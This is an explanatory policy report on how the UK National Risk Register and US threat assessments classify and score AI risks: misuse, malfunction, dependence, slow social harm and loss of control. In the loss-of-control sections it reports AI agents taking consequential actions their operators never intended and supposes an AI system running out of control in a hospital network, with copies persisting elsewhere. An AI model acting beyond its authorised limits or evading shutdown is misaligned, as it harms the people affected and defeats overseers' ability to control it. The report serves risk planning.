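# Assessing AI Risks in National Risk Registers and Whole-of-Government Threat Assessments

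## What a national risk register records and how it is used

A national risk register is a government's list of the most serious risks to the country, each assessed on common scales. Governments keep one because they have to prepare for very different emergencies with one budget and, often, the same people. Floods and terrorist attacks have little in common, and the officials who understand one rarely understand the other. If each department described its own risks in its own terms, ministers would have no good way to tell which needed more preparation. With a register, every department answers the same questions: how bad an emergency could plausibly get, how likely that is, and what the country would need in order to cope.

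The United Kingdom publishes both its National Risk Register (NRR) and much of the method behind it. The first edition came out in 2008, and the current one, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in total, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) had 89. Officials added seven, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and interference in the democratic process. They removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the country now relies less on that gas, according to the Cabinet Office's press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

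A risk must threaten substantial damage to safety, security or critical systems at a national level to be included in the register. This test is broad enough that the 2025 edition covered a plant pest and the insolvency of a fuel supplier as well as nuclear accidents and pandemics.

### The public register and the classified assessment

The NRR is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Civil servants and local emergency planners work from the NSRA, while businesses, charities and academics have the NRR. *About the National Risk Register*, a Cabinet Office page written for the 2023 edition, describes that edition as the first to follow the NSRA's structure and content and to use the same method. Officials declassified more for it than they ever had before. Pat McFadden, the minister then responsible, explained this openness in his foreword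 to the UK Government's 2025 edition by saying that outsiders can scrutinise a published assessment and press the government to do things differently.

Both documents now deal only with acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a cyber attack. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life and can make acute risks worse. Climate change is the standard example, since it makes floods and wildfires more frequent. Antimicrobial resistance is another, because a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked on the bacterial infections that follow the virus.

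The NRR last included chronic risks in 2020. The official reason for removing them is that scoring by probability works badly for systemic, lasting problems. This is fair, since nobody can sensibly put a percentage on climate change "occurring" in the next five years. Chronic risks now have their own document, the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has an entry on artificial intelligence. But at every update of the NSRA and NRR, departments must still give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and aggravate them.

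### One entry, field by field

River flooding is a familiar example of a register entry. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, a page of the 2023 edition, opens with a background paragraph on what causes river floods, whom they hurt most and what protection already exists, such as flood defences and public alerts. The government kept the same wording in 2025.

Every risk in the register also has a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the scenario begins with prolonged heavy rain, perhaps combined with melting snow. Rivers rise over flood defences and breach some of them, flooding homes and businesses in towns and the countryside. People die, and a large number need to be evacuated, many of them with help. Electricity and telecoms fail for days to weeks, and the water supply is also disrupted.

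The scenario's key assumptions are that the flood strikes at night, after two weeks of rain, in a large urban area. These details matter to planners because rescuing people from their beds in the dark is different from moving them in daylight. The public text is still imprecise in places. The scenario allows for floods in several regions at once, but the key assumptions cover a single urban area. In the 2026 guide, two weeks is the length of the event itself, not of the rain before it. The entry gives no figure for power loss beyond "a substantial number" of homes and businesses. Other entries are more precise. In the 2025 pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die.

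The scores depend on the scenario. On the 2026 matrix, river flooding has an impact of 4 out of 5 ("significant"), a score that combines seven kinds of harm, from deaths and injuries to damage to international relations. Its likelihood is 3 out of 5, meaning a 1–5% chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years. That percentage applies only to this scenario, and smaller river floods are far more common.

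Officials also give each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the assessment. They show the uncertainty as lines extending from the dot on the matrix. For the new entry on a digital outage, the likelihood runs from 1% to more than 25% and the impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. That is three of the five bands on each scale. A reader who looked only at the dot would think the assessors were much more certain than they were.

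Under "variations", the entry describes a milder flood, with fewer breaches and more localised damage, and a more severe one in which surface water adds to the flooding on ground that is already saturated. Officials write a separate scenario when a variation would need substantially different planning, so flooding has three: coastal, river and surface water. All three sit in the same cell of the matrix, but they give very different amounts of warning, which the scores don't show. In the UK Government's 2025 edition, there would be five to seven days of forecasts before a coastal flood. Forecasters aim to give at least three days' notice of a river flood, and the areas most at risk of surface water flooding would be warned 6 to 24 hours ahead. An evacuation plan that works for the coast could therefore be useless in a city during a thunderstorm.

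The next field lists the response capabilities the country would need. For river flooding these include the forecasting service, temporary barriers, mobile pumps, more than 100 specialist rescue teams on standby, and help from the military and from other areas. The Environment Agency leads the operational work and would coordinate any response across England with the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. The last field covers recovery, which would take more than two years after a flood on this scale, with likely long-term contamination of farmland and effects on people's mental and physical health that last for years.

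Much of that equipment and organisation would be useful in other emergencies. People who have lost their homes need shelter whether a river or a chemical leak drove them out. Planners use the term "common consequences" for effects that many risks share, such as loss of power or mass casualties. Under the all-hazards approach, they build general capabilities to deal with these consequences whatever their cause. The UK Government's general capabilities include national stockpiles and expert response teams.

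### From identification to local plans

Officials identify risks for the NSRA by consulting experts across government departments, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the scientific community, universities and industry. Each risk then gets a risk owner, the department or agency responsible for assessing it. In the UK this is usually the lead government department, which deals with the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the government's resilience strategy, the department assesses the impact and likelihood of its risk over the next two to five years and must also ensure that planning, response and recovery arrangements are in place.

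It makes sense for the responsible department to assess a risk, because it has the expertise, the contacts and the powers. But this also means that the department judges the seriousness of a problem it will have to answer for. A high score may bring money and attention, or awkward questions about why so little has happened.

Partly for that reason, panels of technical and scientific experts review the risks. Each panel has an independent chair and draws its members from industry, charities, universities and local bodies as well as from government. The panels add to or correct the information the owner submitted, point out where it is uncertain, and help resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores. A separate panel considers whether a risk would create new vulnerabilities or worsen existing inequalities. As the government describes them, all of these tasks are advisory.

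Ministers become involved when an assessment calls for a decision. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described this process for catastrophic risks. The lead department works through a risk board, which the Cabinet Office co-chairs where appropriate, and issues then go to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers, for a collective decision. The government also accepted that some emergencies, such as a pandemic or a national power cut, are too big for one department to lead, so the Cabinet Office now takes a stronger and more directive role in them.

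Most of the practical response happens locally. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of an area's emergency services, councils and health bodies. Wales has four, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. The forums use the classified NSRA and produce their own community risk registers. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the forum for one English county, re-scored the national risks for its area using the same likelihood bands. In London, the city's resilience partnership first adapts the national risks into a London Risk Register. A borough can then adapt that register again, as the Hillingdon Resilience Forum does for an area in the west of the city in its *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*.

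Priorities change between the national and local levels. The government's 2026 guide gives examples from local forums across England, including coastal surges in Norfolk, livestock disease in West Mercia and high-rise buildings in London. None of the examples mentions AI; the closest is Thames Valley's "increasing reliance on technology".

Businesses are also supposed to use the register, especially those that run power, water, transport and other critical infrastructure. They can test their continuity plans against a scenario to find out, for example, whether a backup generator would last. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, discusses how companies can compare their own risk priorities with the national ones. But the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in *Are we ready?* (2026) that businesses still "sit on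 the fringes" of resilience planning.

### What a register does not do

The Cabinet Office describes the NRR as a planning tool, not a prediction. A reasonable worst case is by design worse than what will probably happen, and the real event may differ from it in kind as well as in degree. For example, the government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious risks for years before Covid-19, but it had built the scenario around influenza, not a coronavirus. Officials had reasoned that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. They have since replaced the scenario with a more general one.

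A register does not list everything that could go wrong. The UK Government explains in the 2025 edition that the NSRA should contain a representative range of risks, broad enough to serve as a basis for planning for common consequences. A risk's absence therefore does not prove that officials think it negligible. A workable plan may already exist for an unlisted risk if its effects resemble those of a listed one, but the omission matters much more if its effects are new.

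Officials leave a small number of highly sensitive risks out of the published register on grounds of national security or commercial confidentiality. They also merge some sensitive risks into groups and plot only the average score. "Cyber attacks on infrastructure" is one such group, so a reader cannot tell from the matrix which of these attacks worries the government most.

Entries also mostly describe emergencies one at a time. In *National Security* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis said that the government encourages policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at every update. But eight months later, the Lords committee found that current plans are out of date because they largely address single emergencies, when several may happen at once or set each other off.

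### The AI-related threats at issue

Artificial intelligence is awkward to fit into this scheme because the term covers five different but overlapping dangers, only some of which resemble a flood.

- Misuse, where people use AI to do deliberate harm. AI can automate cyber attacks and lower the skill that an attacker needs, as the UK Government notes in its 2026 guide. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has said that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons, according to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee.
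- Malfunction, where an AI system fails or makes bad decisions though nobody intends harm. It might be balancing a power grid or deciding which hospital patients to treat first.
- Loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain.
- Dependence on AI systems, where essential services rely on AI so heavily that they cannot carry on without it. The global IT outage of July 2024 began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike and did not involve AI, but it is a fair model of what happens when many organisations lose the same software at the same moment.
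- Slow social harm, which builds up without any single event that would set off an emergency response. The Cabinet Office describes overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and warns that realistic fake videos and images could divide communities and weaken confidence in public institutions.

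## Deciding whether AI is a separate risk, a driver of other risks or a long-term trend

AI is harder to place in a national risk register than an event such as a flood, because it is a technology that people attack with, depend on and sometimes fail to control. Assessors can give it acute entries of its own, or treat it as a driver, which changes the likelihood or impact of other listed risks and doesn't need its own entry. They can also list it with climate change as a chronic risk, or divide it among all three categories. The choice matters because an acute entry requires someone to write a scenario, and without one assessors can't score the risk or list what responders would need.

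### Four places to put AI

An AI threat with its own entry in the risk register gets the same treatment as river flooding, including a department responsible for it. Ministers can see it alongside pandemics and power cuts on the risk matrix, but the entry doesn't show how much AI adds to the other risks.

An AI entry would also be hard to define. Nobody can write one reasonable worst-case scenario for "AI", because a forged video before an election and a faulty model in a hospital would unfold in completely different ways. Similarly, the UK register has an entry for a national power outage but none for electricity itself. Separate AI entries therefore have to describe particular events, which tend to overlap with events already on the list. Suppose officials put the chance of a crippling cyber attack on hospitals at 8%, assuming that attackers will use whatever tools they can get. They then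 add an "AI-enabled cyber attack on hospitals" at 6%. The first figure already includes most of the second. The risk matrix now has two dots for roughly the same danger, and a minister who allocates money by the number of dots will fund it twice.

Treating AI as a driver avoids this double counting. The owner of each existing risk works out how much AI raises its likelihood or impact, and adjusts the scores. For attacks, this means estimating the uplift, which is how much AI increases what an attacker can do or how often an attack succeeds. The UK's method can include this estimate. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), officials scored the likelihood of a malicious risk by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. AI could change capability and vulnerability without changing intent. In *The impact of AI on cyber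 threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale.

Treating AI as a driver of other risks spreads its effect across many entries, where it can be missed. The UK's likelihood bands are wide, and the fourth runs from 5% to 25%. If AI doubles the likelihood of an attack from 6% to 12%, the attack stays in the same place on the risk matrix. If AI does the same to ten independent entries, the chance that at least one of them happens rises from about 46% to about 72%, but the matrix still looks the same. The entries wouldn't really be independent, since a new hacking tool would reach many attackers at about the same time. That makes several emergencies at once more likely than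 these figures imply, which the matrix wouldn't show either.

Treating AI only as a driver also limits the assessment to its effects on risks already on the register. The officials responsible for water and hospitals can each report how AI affects their own area, but a danger that falls outside every listed official's area is left out without anyone having decided to exclude it.

Listing AI as a chronic risk suits harms that don't happen as a single event, such as job losses, biased decisions or a gradual loss of trust in what people see and hear. But the label draws attention away from the sudden events that a trend can produce, and it makes the whole subject easy to put off. Officials may agree that AI is a serious risk and still have no plan for responding to a sudden incident.

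The remaining option is to combine these approaches, as the UK already does for health. It treats antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and a pandemic as an acute one. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) then covers acute health emergencies in more detail than the national register, with a reasonable worst-case scenario for each. Only a mixture could cover all five of the AI dangers described earlier, from misuse to slow social harm. It requires a good deal of bookkeeping, though, because somebody has to decide which document contains the score for a given event, and the others have to refer to it. Otherwise, the double counting returns, or each owner assumes that the threat is in somebody else's document.

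### From a foreword to a chronic risk

The UK reached its present mixture in stages. In the foreword to the 2023 register, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and bringing "a number of risks" along with opportunities, but none of the 89 risks in that edition was about AI. The edition also left out chronic risks, for which the government was still setting up a separate process, so AI had not been assessed as a chronic risk either.

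The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, objected to this. Its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* put AI first among ten areas for further work, because the register left AI out of its acute risks even though it said AI risks could be both chronic and acute. CLTR's examples of acute effects were accidents, cyber attacks and false information, all of which AI could make worse.

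Accidents and cyber attacks were already in the register, so these examples show that nobody had visibly applied AI to them as a driver, not that an entry was missing. CLTR's complaint therefore supports writing AI into the existing scenarios at least as well as it supports giving AI its own scenario. CLTR also wanted the register to name the department or team responsible for each cross-cutting risk. This matters most for a driver, because it can affect twenty entries without being the responsibility of any of their owners.

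The government instead referred to AI as a chronic risk in the 2025 edition. In July 2025 it published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first assessment devoted to medium- and long-term risks, with four pages on AI.

### AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science had to devise a method to assess 26 chronic risks in seven themes. They first gathered published evidence on each risk, which experts from across government and universities then challenged. To assess the future, they used existing government scenarios and ran workshops where there were none. In the last stage, which they call impact mapping, they worked out which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They did not score any risk's likelihood or impact from 1 to 5. A reader can learn a lot about how AI might develop, but can't tell whether it deserves more preparation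 than, say, foodborne disease, which is in the same document.

The AI entry concentrates on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and draws on a broad range of evidence. It cites a 2023 government review's figure that the computing power used to train leading models was doubling every three to four months. Models can reproduce biases in their training data, and attackers can plant harmful data there to skew the results. Criminals use AI to commit fraud and produce images of child abuse. Automation could put people out of work and so shrink the tax base. The entry's short-term forecast is that disinformation will feed mistrust and freely available models will help less skilled attackers. For the longer term, it describes the number of lost jobs as uncertain and warns of an arms race that would make international agreement harder.

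The impact map connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of global technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. Two are acute: cyber attacks, which AI could make more sophisticated, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, since somebody might use frontier AI to design a bioweapon.

The map offers these links only as examples, but both acute examples are deliberate attacks. The entry has no example of an accident, such as an AI system failing while it balances a power grid, although accidents came first on CLTR's list two years earlier. It also doesn't discuss loss of control, beyond a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures.

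The document splits its coverage of dependence on AI across several entries. The entry on digital platforms notes that online services are making more use of AI, and separately links reliance on platforms to the acute risk of a technological failure in critical financial infrastructure. The entry on the dominance of technology companies reports that two firms hold 70–90% of the UK cloud market and says that the wealth of the largest firms concentrates AI risk. A reader who wants to know what would happen if a widely used AI service failed has to combine three entries, none of which describes such a failure.

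The analysis also encourages organisations to combine chronic risks into scenarios of their own. Its worked example joins AI to cyber threats and skills shortages. Ransomware designed with AI makes attacks more frequent and more severe, and many firms remain exposed because there aren't enough trained people to hire to defend them. A workshop group could make good use of this example by tracing the consequences over 20 years and then choosing what to change now. An assessor for the national register could do much less with it, because it describes conditions in which an emergency would be more likely, rather than a specific emergency with a date, a target and a number of people affected.

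### What changed in 2026

The UK Government's 2026 guide connects the two documents by requiring risk owners to show how chronic risks such as AI aggravate acute events. AI is therefore still classed as a chronic risk but must now also be treated as a driver of other risks. This largely meets CLTR's objection. It also assigns the question to the people best able to answer it, since the officials who own the water risk know far more than a central AI team would about what an AI-assisted attacker could do to a pumping station.

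As with any driver, however, officials applying the rule start from the existing list of risks and ask how AI affects each one, so they will find a new danger only if it resembles an old one. Outsiders also can't check the results, because the guide's only example is cyber attacks and it doesn't show how much AI raised any score.

Six of the risks that officials reported adding in 2026 are digital or concern democracy. The descriptions below draw on the guide, the Cabinet Office's announcement and Infosecurity Magazine's account.

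| Risk added in 2026 | Scenario | Where AI could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers get into one or more shared data centres and steal data; restoring information could take years | A tool for the attackers |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | An accident or system failure disrupts data infrastructure nationally | One of the services that would stop |
| Digital resilience failure | A mass IT outage shuts down communications, transport, border control and emergency services | Possibly the software that fails |
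| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems; recovery could take months | A tool for the attackers |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Police lose access to intelligence, and the attack compromises investigations | A tool for the attackers |
| Interference in the democratic process | Attacks on election systems, leaks of hacked material, intimidation, or a worsening of online information | One way to fabricate convincing material |

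The official lists differ slightly. The Cabinet Office counts the attack on police systems among the seven additions, while the guide's summary of the changes lists seven without it. The other two additions in the guide are disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

None of the six is about AI, and every scenario still works if AI is taken out. Hackers were attacking water companies, and states were interfering in elections, long before language models, and the outage that inspired the digital resilience entry came from an ordinary software update. Readers of the official material could think otherwise, because the Cabinet Office presented the new cyber risks in the context of AI's rapid spread, and the guide discusses the outage and data infrastructure risks under the heading "technology and AI". AI may well be a reason why officials thought these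 risks had become more pressing, but a planner looking to the entries for guidance on AI itself would find scenarios that don't depend on it.

The scores don't help separate AI's contribution either. All three cyber attacks in the table have the same likelihood, 5–25%, and the same "moderate" impact. AI may have raised the likelihood of one far more than the others, but the band is so wide that nobody outside government could tell.

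In April 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) announced a letter from four MPs asking the government to add certain risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty", or control over the digital services it relies on. The July edition partly met this request by covering sudden outages, which emergency planners can act on, but the slow build-up of reliance on a few global suppliers remains in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

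### The answer on loss of control

In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which AI escapes control. Jarvis (2026), replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say yes or no, but said that officials keep all risks under review and that the 2025 register and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* already treated AI as a chronic risk. A separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios. When the new edition came out five months later, the additions that officials announced did not include a loss-of-control scenario.

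This doesn't prove that the classified NSRA has no such scenario, since a minister would be unlikely to reveal a highly sensitive risk in a written answer. But secrecy is a weak explanation, because ministers discuss loss of control in public and the government could publish a scenario without its sensitive details, as it does for terrorist attacks. The minister would probably also have given the same answer if another department were responsible for the subject. More likely, officials had assessed loss of control as an AI problem and not yet as a national emergency, though nobody outside government can be sure.

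### A rule for placing a threat

The register's three flood scenarios all involve damage from water, but each needs different planning. They provide most of a rule for classifying risks, which is to group them by the response they need and consider the cause only where it changes that response.

The assessor should first ask whether an AI threat could plausibly cause a sudden emergency of national scale within the assessment window, the period over which officials judge likelihood (two years for malicious risks and five for others). If it couldn't, it is a chronic risk for now. If it could, the assessor should then ask whether the plans for an existing entry would cope. If so, AI is a driver of that risk, and the entry's owner should revise its scenario and scores. Otherwise, the threat needs its own scenario. Only one entry should carry the score for any given event, and other entries should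 refer to it.

**AI-assisted cyber attack** easily passes the first test. Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), and two years is the window for malicious risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that there was evidence of AI having assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. But the ministry's staff would have to do much the same things whether or not the attackers had used AI: contain the intrusion, restore systems and keep paying people. AI is therefore a driver here, and a separate entry would count the same attacks twice.

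AI is a fast-moving driver, though. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026). In those tests, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that pace held for a two-year window, the length would grow about 28-fold. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more successful attacks, since defenders have the same models. Even so, a risk owner who based the score on attackers' current tools would be assessing only the start of the window. The scenario may need rewriting as well. In the new water entry, attackers break into one company. If AI lets the same people attack ten at once, a response planned for one company won't have enough engineers.

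**Failure of a widely used AI service.** How to classify this risk depends on how the service fails. If it stops working, the new entry on digital resilience failure already covers most of the consequences, and the guide's matrix rates that entry 4 out of 5 for both likelihood and impact. The entry's owner could add a variation in which the failed software is an AI model and the staff who used to do the work by hand have left. Planners would recognise this kind of outage, though it would be worse than the one in July 2024.

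A service that keeps running but gives wrong answers is a different problem from an outage. For example, an update could make a model used in many hospitals put the wrong patients first. A plan triggered by an outage would not start. Responders would have to notice the error, find the patients it had already affected and persuade hospitals to switch off something that appears to work. Existing plans for an IT failure would help little with these tasks, so this kind of failure deserves its own scenario once enough hospitals rely on the same model for the damage to be national. Until then, it belongs with the chronic risks, with a note of how many hospitals would have to rely on the model to reach that threshold.

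**Loss of control.** The first question is the difficult one for this risk. In September 2026 Narayan reported to Parliament real incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. These incidents were some way short of a national emergency, and an assessor could reasonably say that there is little evidence for one within five years. But the inclusion test is whether a risk is plausible, and a government that is already preparing for serious incidents with AI agents has in effect accepted that such incidents are plausible.

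On the second question, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding to it will take new expertise and capabilities. This is very close to the condition under which officials write a separate scenario.

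Loss of control should have its own scenario because it may need a different response from other cyber threats. There may be no attacker to arrest, bargain with or deter, and the people who best understand the system may work for a company in another country. Planners would have to settle in advance who can order a shutdown and what to do if copies of the system are still running elsewhere. There is still a case for linking the scenario to cyber attacks, since an AI system out of control in a hospital's network might do the same damage as a criminal gang. The government is also considering loss of control as part of its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would treat it as another threat to essential services. The hospital damage should therefore be scored in the loss of control scenario and cross-referenced from the cyber entries.

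## Where other governments have put AI in their national assessments

The UK scores its national risks on common scales but has not published a score for AI itself. Other governments have often covered AI in threat assessments instead, which address only part of what a risk register covers.

### Threat assessments and risk assessments

A threat assessment describes adversaries and trends: who might want to harm the country, what they are able to do, and how that is changing. A risk assessment also weighs vulnerability, meaning how exposed the country is, and consequence, meaning how much damage would follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a report on AI and global security, uses a formula that is common in national security work:

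Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a shorter briefing for policymakers, applies these terms to cyber attacks. The threat is that AI tools speed up an attacker's work, from scouting a target to writing the code that breaks into it, so people who already meant harm can do more of it. The vulnerabilities are complicated digital systems and staff who fall for targeted deception. The consequences can go far beyond one breach, because a failure may spread through connected systems, or a government may misread an attack and escalate.

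Some invented figures show why all three terms matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hostile group will try to shut down a water company in the next two years, and a 20% chance that an attempt would succeed and cut off 100,000 people. The likelihood of the whole scenario is 10%. If AI raises the chance of an attempt to 60% and the chance of success to 40%, the likelihood becomes 24%. A threat assessment would correctly report that attackers had become more active and better equipped. But the water company could reduce the chance of success by separating its pumps from the internet. It could also keep enough manual valves to restore supplies within a day. A planner needs to know about both options, though neither concerns the attacker. On the UK's scales, the threat and the vulnerability together determine the likelihood score, and the consequence determines the impact score.

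The multiplication is a simplification. Attackers prefer targets they expect to beat, so weak defences also attract more attempts, and the terms aren't independent.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that the formula fits misuse much better than malfunction. In the Federation's briefing, assessing the "threat" means identifying who acts and why. If a faulty model puts the wrong hospital patients first, there is no adversary for an analyst to find. Loss of control is even harder to place. The briefing recommends asking anyone who proposes an AI policy whether the actor they have in mind is a human, a human working with AI, or an autonomous AI system. An intelligence agency is well equipped to study the human actors, but it is less obvious that it should be the main assessor of software that no foreign power controls.

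### The United States: a register ordered, a threat assessment published

President Trump's executive order of 18 March 2025, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), requires a US National Risk Register. It gave the national security adviser, working with the budget director and relevant agencies, 240 days to develop a register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and their users. Officials must revise the register at least every four years.

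Under the order, the figures are meant to inform federal budget priorities, the work of the intelligence agencies, and investment by states and private companies. If they did, a high score would directly affect spending.

Such a register may cover only part of the AI problem. The order doesn't mention AI, and its examples of risks are cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather. An AI-assisted attack on a power company would clearly count as a malign risk to infrastructure. A literal reading would leave out an AI malfunction, which is neither natural nor malign, along with an outage caused by a bad software update. Loss of control would count only if "malign" can describe a system that causes harm without any person intending it. Officials could read the phrase broadly, and it would be odd if they excluded every industrial accident, but the wording favours natural hazards and deliberate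 attacks.

The order also directs officials to move away from an all-hazards approach in national preparedness policy and towards a "risk-informed" one in infrastructure policy. There is a reasonable case for this, since a government that spreads its efforts equally across all hazards may not prepare properly for any of them. But the change is a particular problem for AI, because general capabilities are most useful when nobody can say how an emergency will begin, and funding based on quantified risks will tend not to go to a risk that is hard to quantify. The order also gives more responsibility to states, local governments and individuals. A county can make sure its hospital can work without software for a week, but it has little influence over a model that a company trains in another state.

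The 240-day deadline for the register passed on 13 November 2025, and no public version had come to light by early December 2026. A finished register may still exist inside government, because the order requires the national security adviser to "publish" a resilience strategy but only to coordinate the register's development. But keeping the register secret would defeat part of its purpose, because companies and states can't base their investments on figures they haven't seen.

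The U.S. intelligence agencies, by contrast, have to report in public every year. Their latest Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March, covers the most direct and serious threats to the country, primarily over the next year. That is a shorter period than either of the UK's assessment windows. AI has its own section under "technological challenges", next to quantum computing.

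Most of that section is about competition. The agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, using its large pool of talent, its data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They describe the design and domestic production of advanced chips as an economic and geopolitical priority. They report that AI has influenced the choice of targets in recent wars, and that it could help to design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They add that people must carefully engineer out the risks of autonomy before militaries and intelligence services deploy such systems widely, but they don't describe what would happen if these efforts failed.

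The assessment gives no likelihood score, impact score or scenario for any of this. Even its precise figures measure what an adversary could do. For example, the agencies project that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. A planner would still need to know how likely anyone is to fire them, how many would get past the defences and what they would hit.

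The US assessment places AI in almost the opposite way to the UK's. British officials have no AI entry among their acute risks but must consider how AI worsens each of them. The American agencies give AI its own section, where they note that it could influence cyber operations, but their cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs without mentioning AI. Their section on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons doesn't mention AI either, although it discusses other technologies that could lead to new biological threats. A reader defending a hospital network would learn that AI matters a great deal and that ransomware is getting faster, but not how the two are connected.

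Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the intelligence report also omitted disinformation. This is consistent with the 2025 executive order, which excluded disinformation policies from its infrastructure review and left them to a separate process. The UK, by contrast, has added an entry on interference in the democratic process to its risk register.

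A threat assessment is meant to warn of foreign dangers, so it would be unfair to fault it for not being a risk register. Judging how well an American water company could cope with one of those dangers would take different experts, and no public document provides that assessment.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the testing of models

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force on AI and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump has tried to rename AI "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by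 DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting the interests of Americans. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

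Clayton's office produces the Annual Threat Assessment, so this arrangement lets the person coordinating AI policy see classified information about what adversaries are doing with AI. It also gives the group direct access to the president. But none of the members named in these reports runs an emergency management agency, and the announcement, as Fortune reported it, didn't ask the group to assess what would follow from a serious AI failure. The national security adviser is responsible for the risk register, and nothing in the order or the announcement connects the register to the group, so an AI scenario could be left out of both the register and the group's work.

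A US executive order from June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order asks companies, but does not require them, to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. It also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The test results would help anyone scoring a cyber risk, because they show what an attacker with the newest model might manage. Whether an attack would succeed also depends on the target, which these tests don't measure.

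### An earlier attempt at a risk assessment

The United States published an assessment that covered AI alongside other hazards. In 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of the worst dangers of the next 30 years. The assessment's threshold for severity was far higher than a national register's. The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) records that the Act defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. A global catastrophic risk is one that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide.

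*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It describes each risk's worst consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, did the analysis at a research centre it runs for the Department of Homeland Security.

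The natural hazards were by far the easiest to estimate. Based on the geological record, the chance of a supereruption is about 1 in 15,000 a year, or roughly 0.2% over the Act's 30 years. Asteroids large enough to destroy a city arrive about once a century. Nuclear war had no such record, and published estimates of its probability this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

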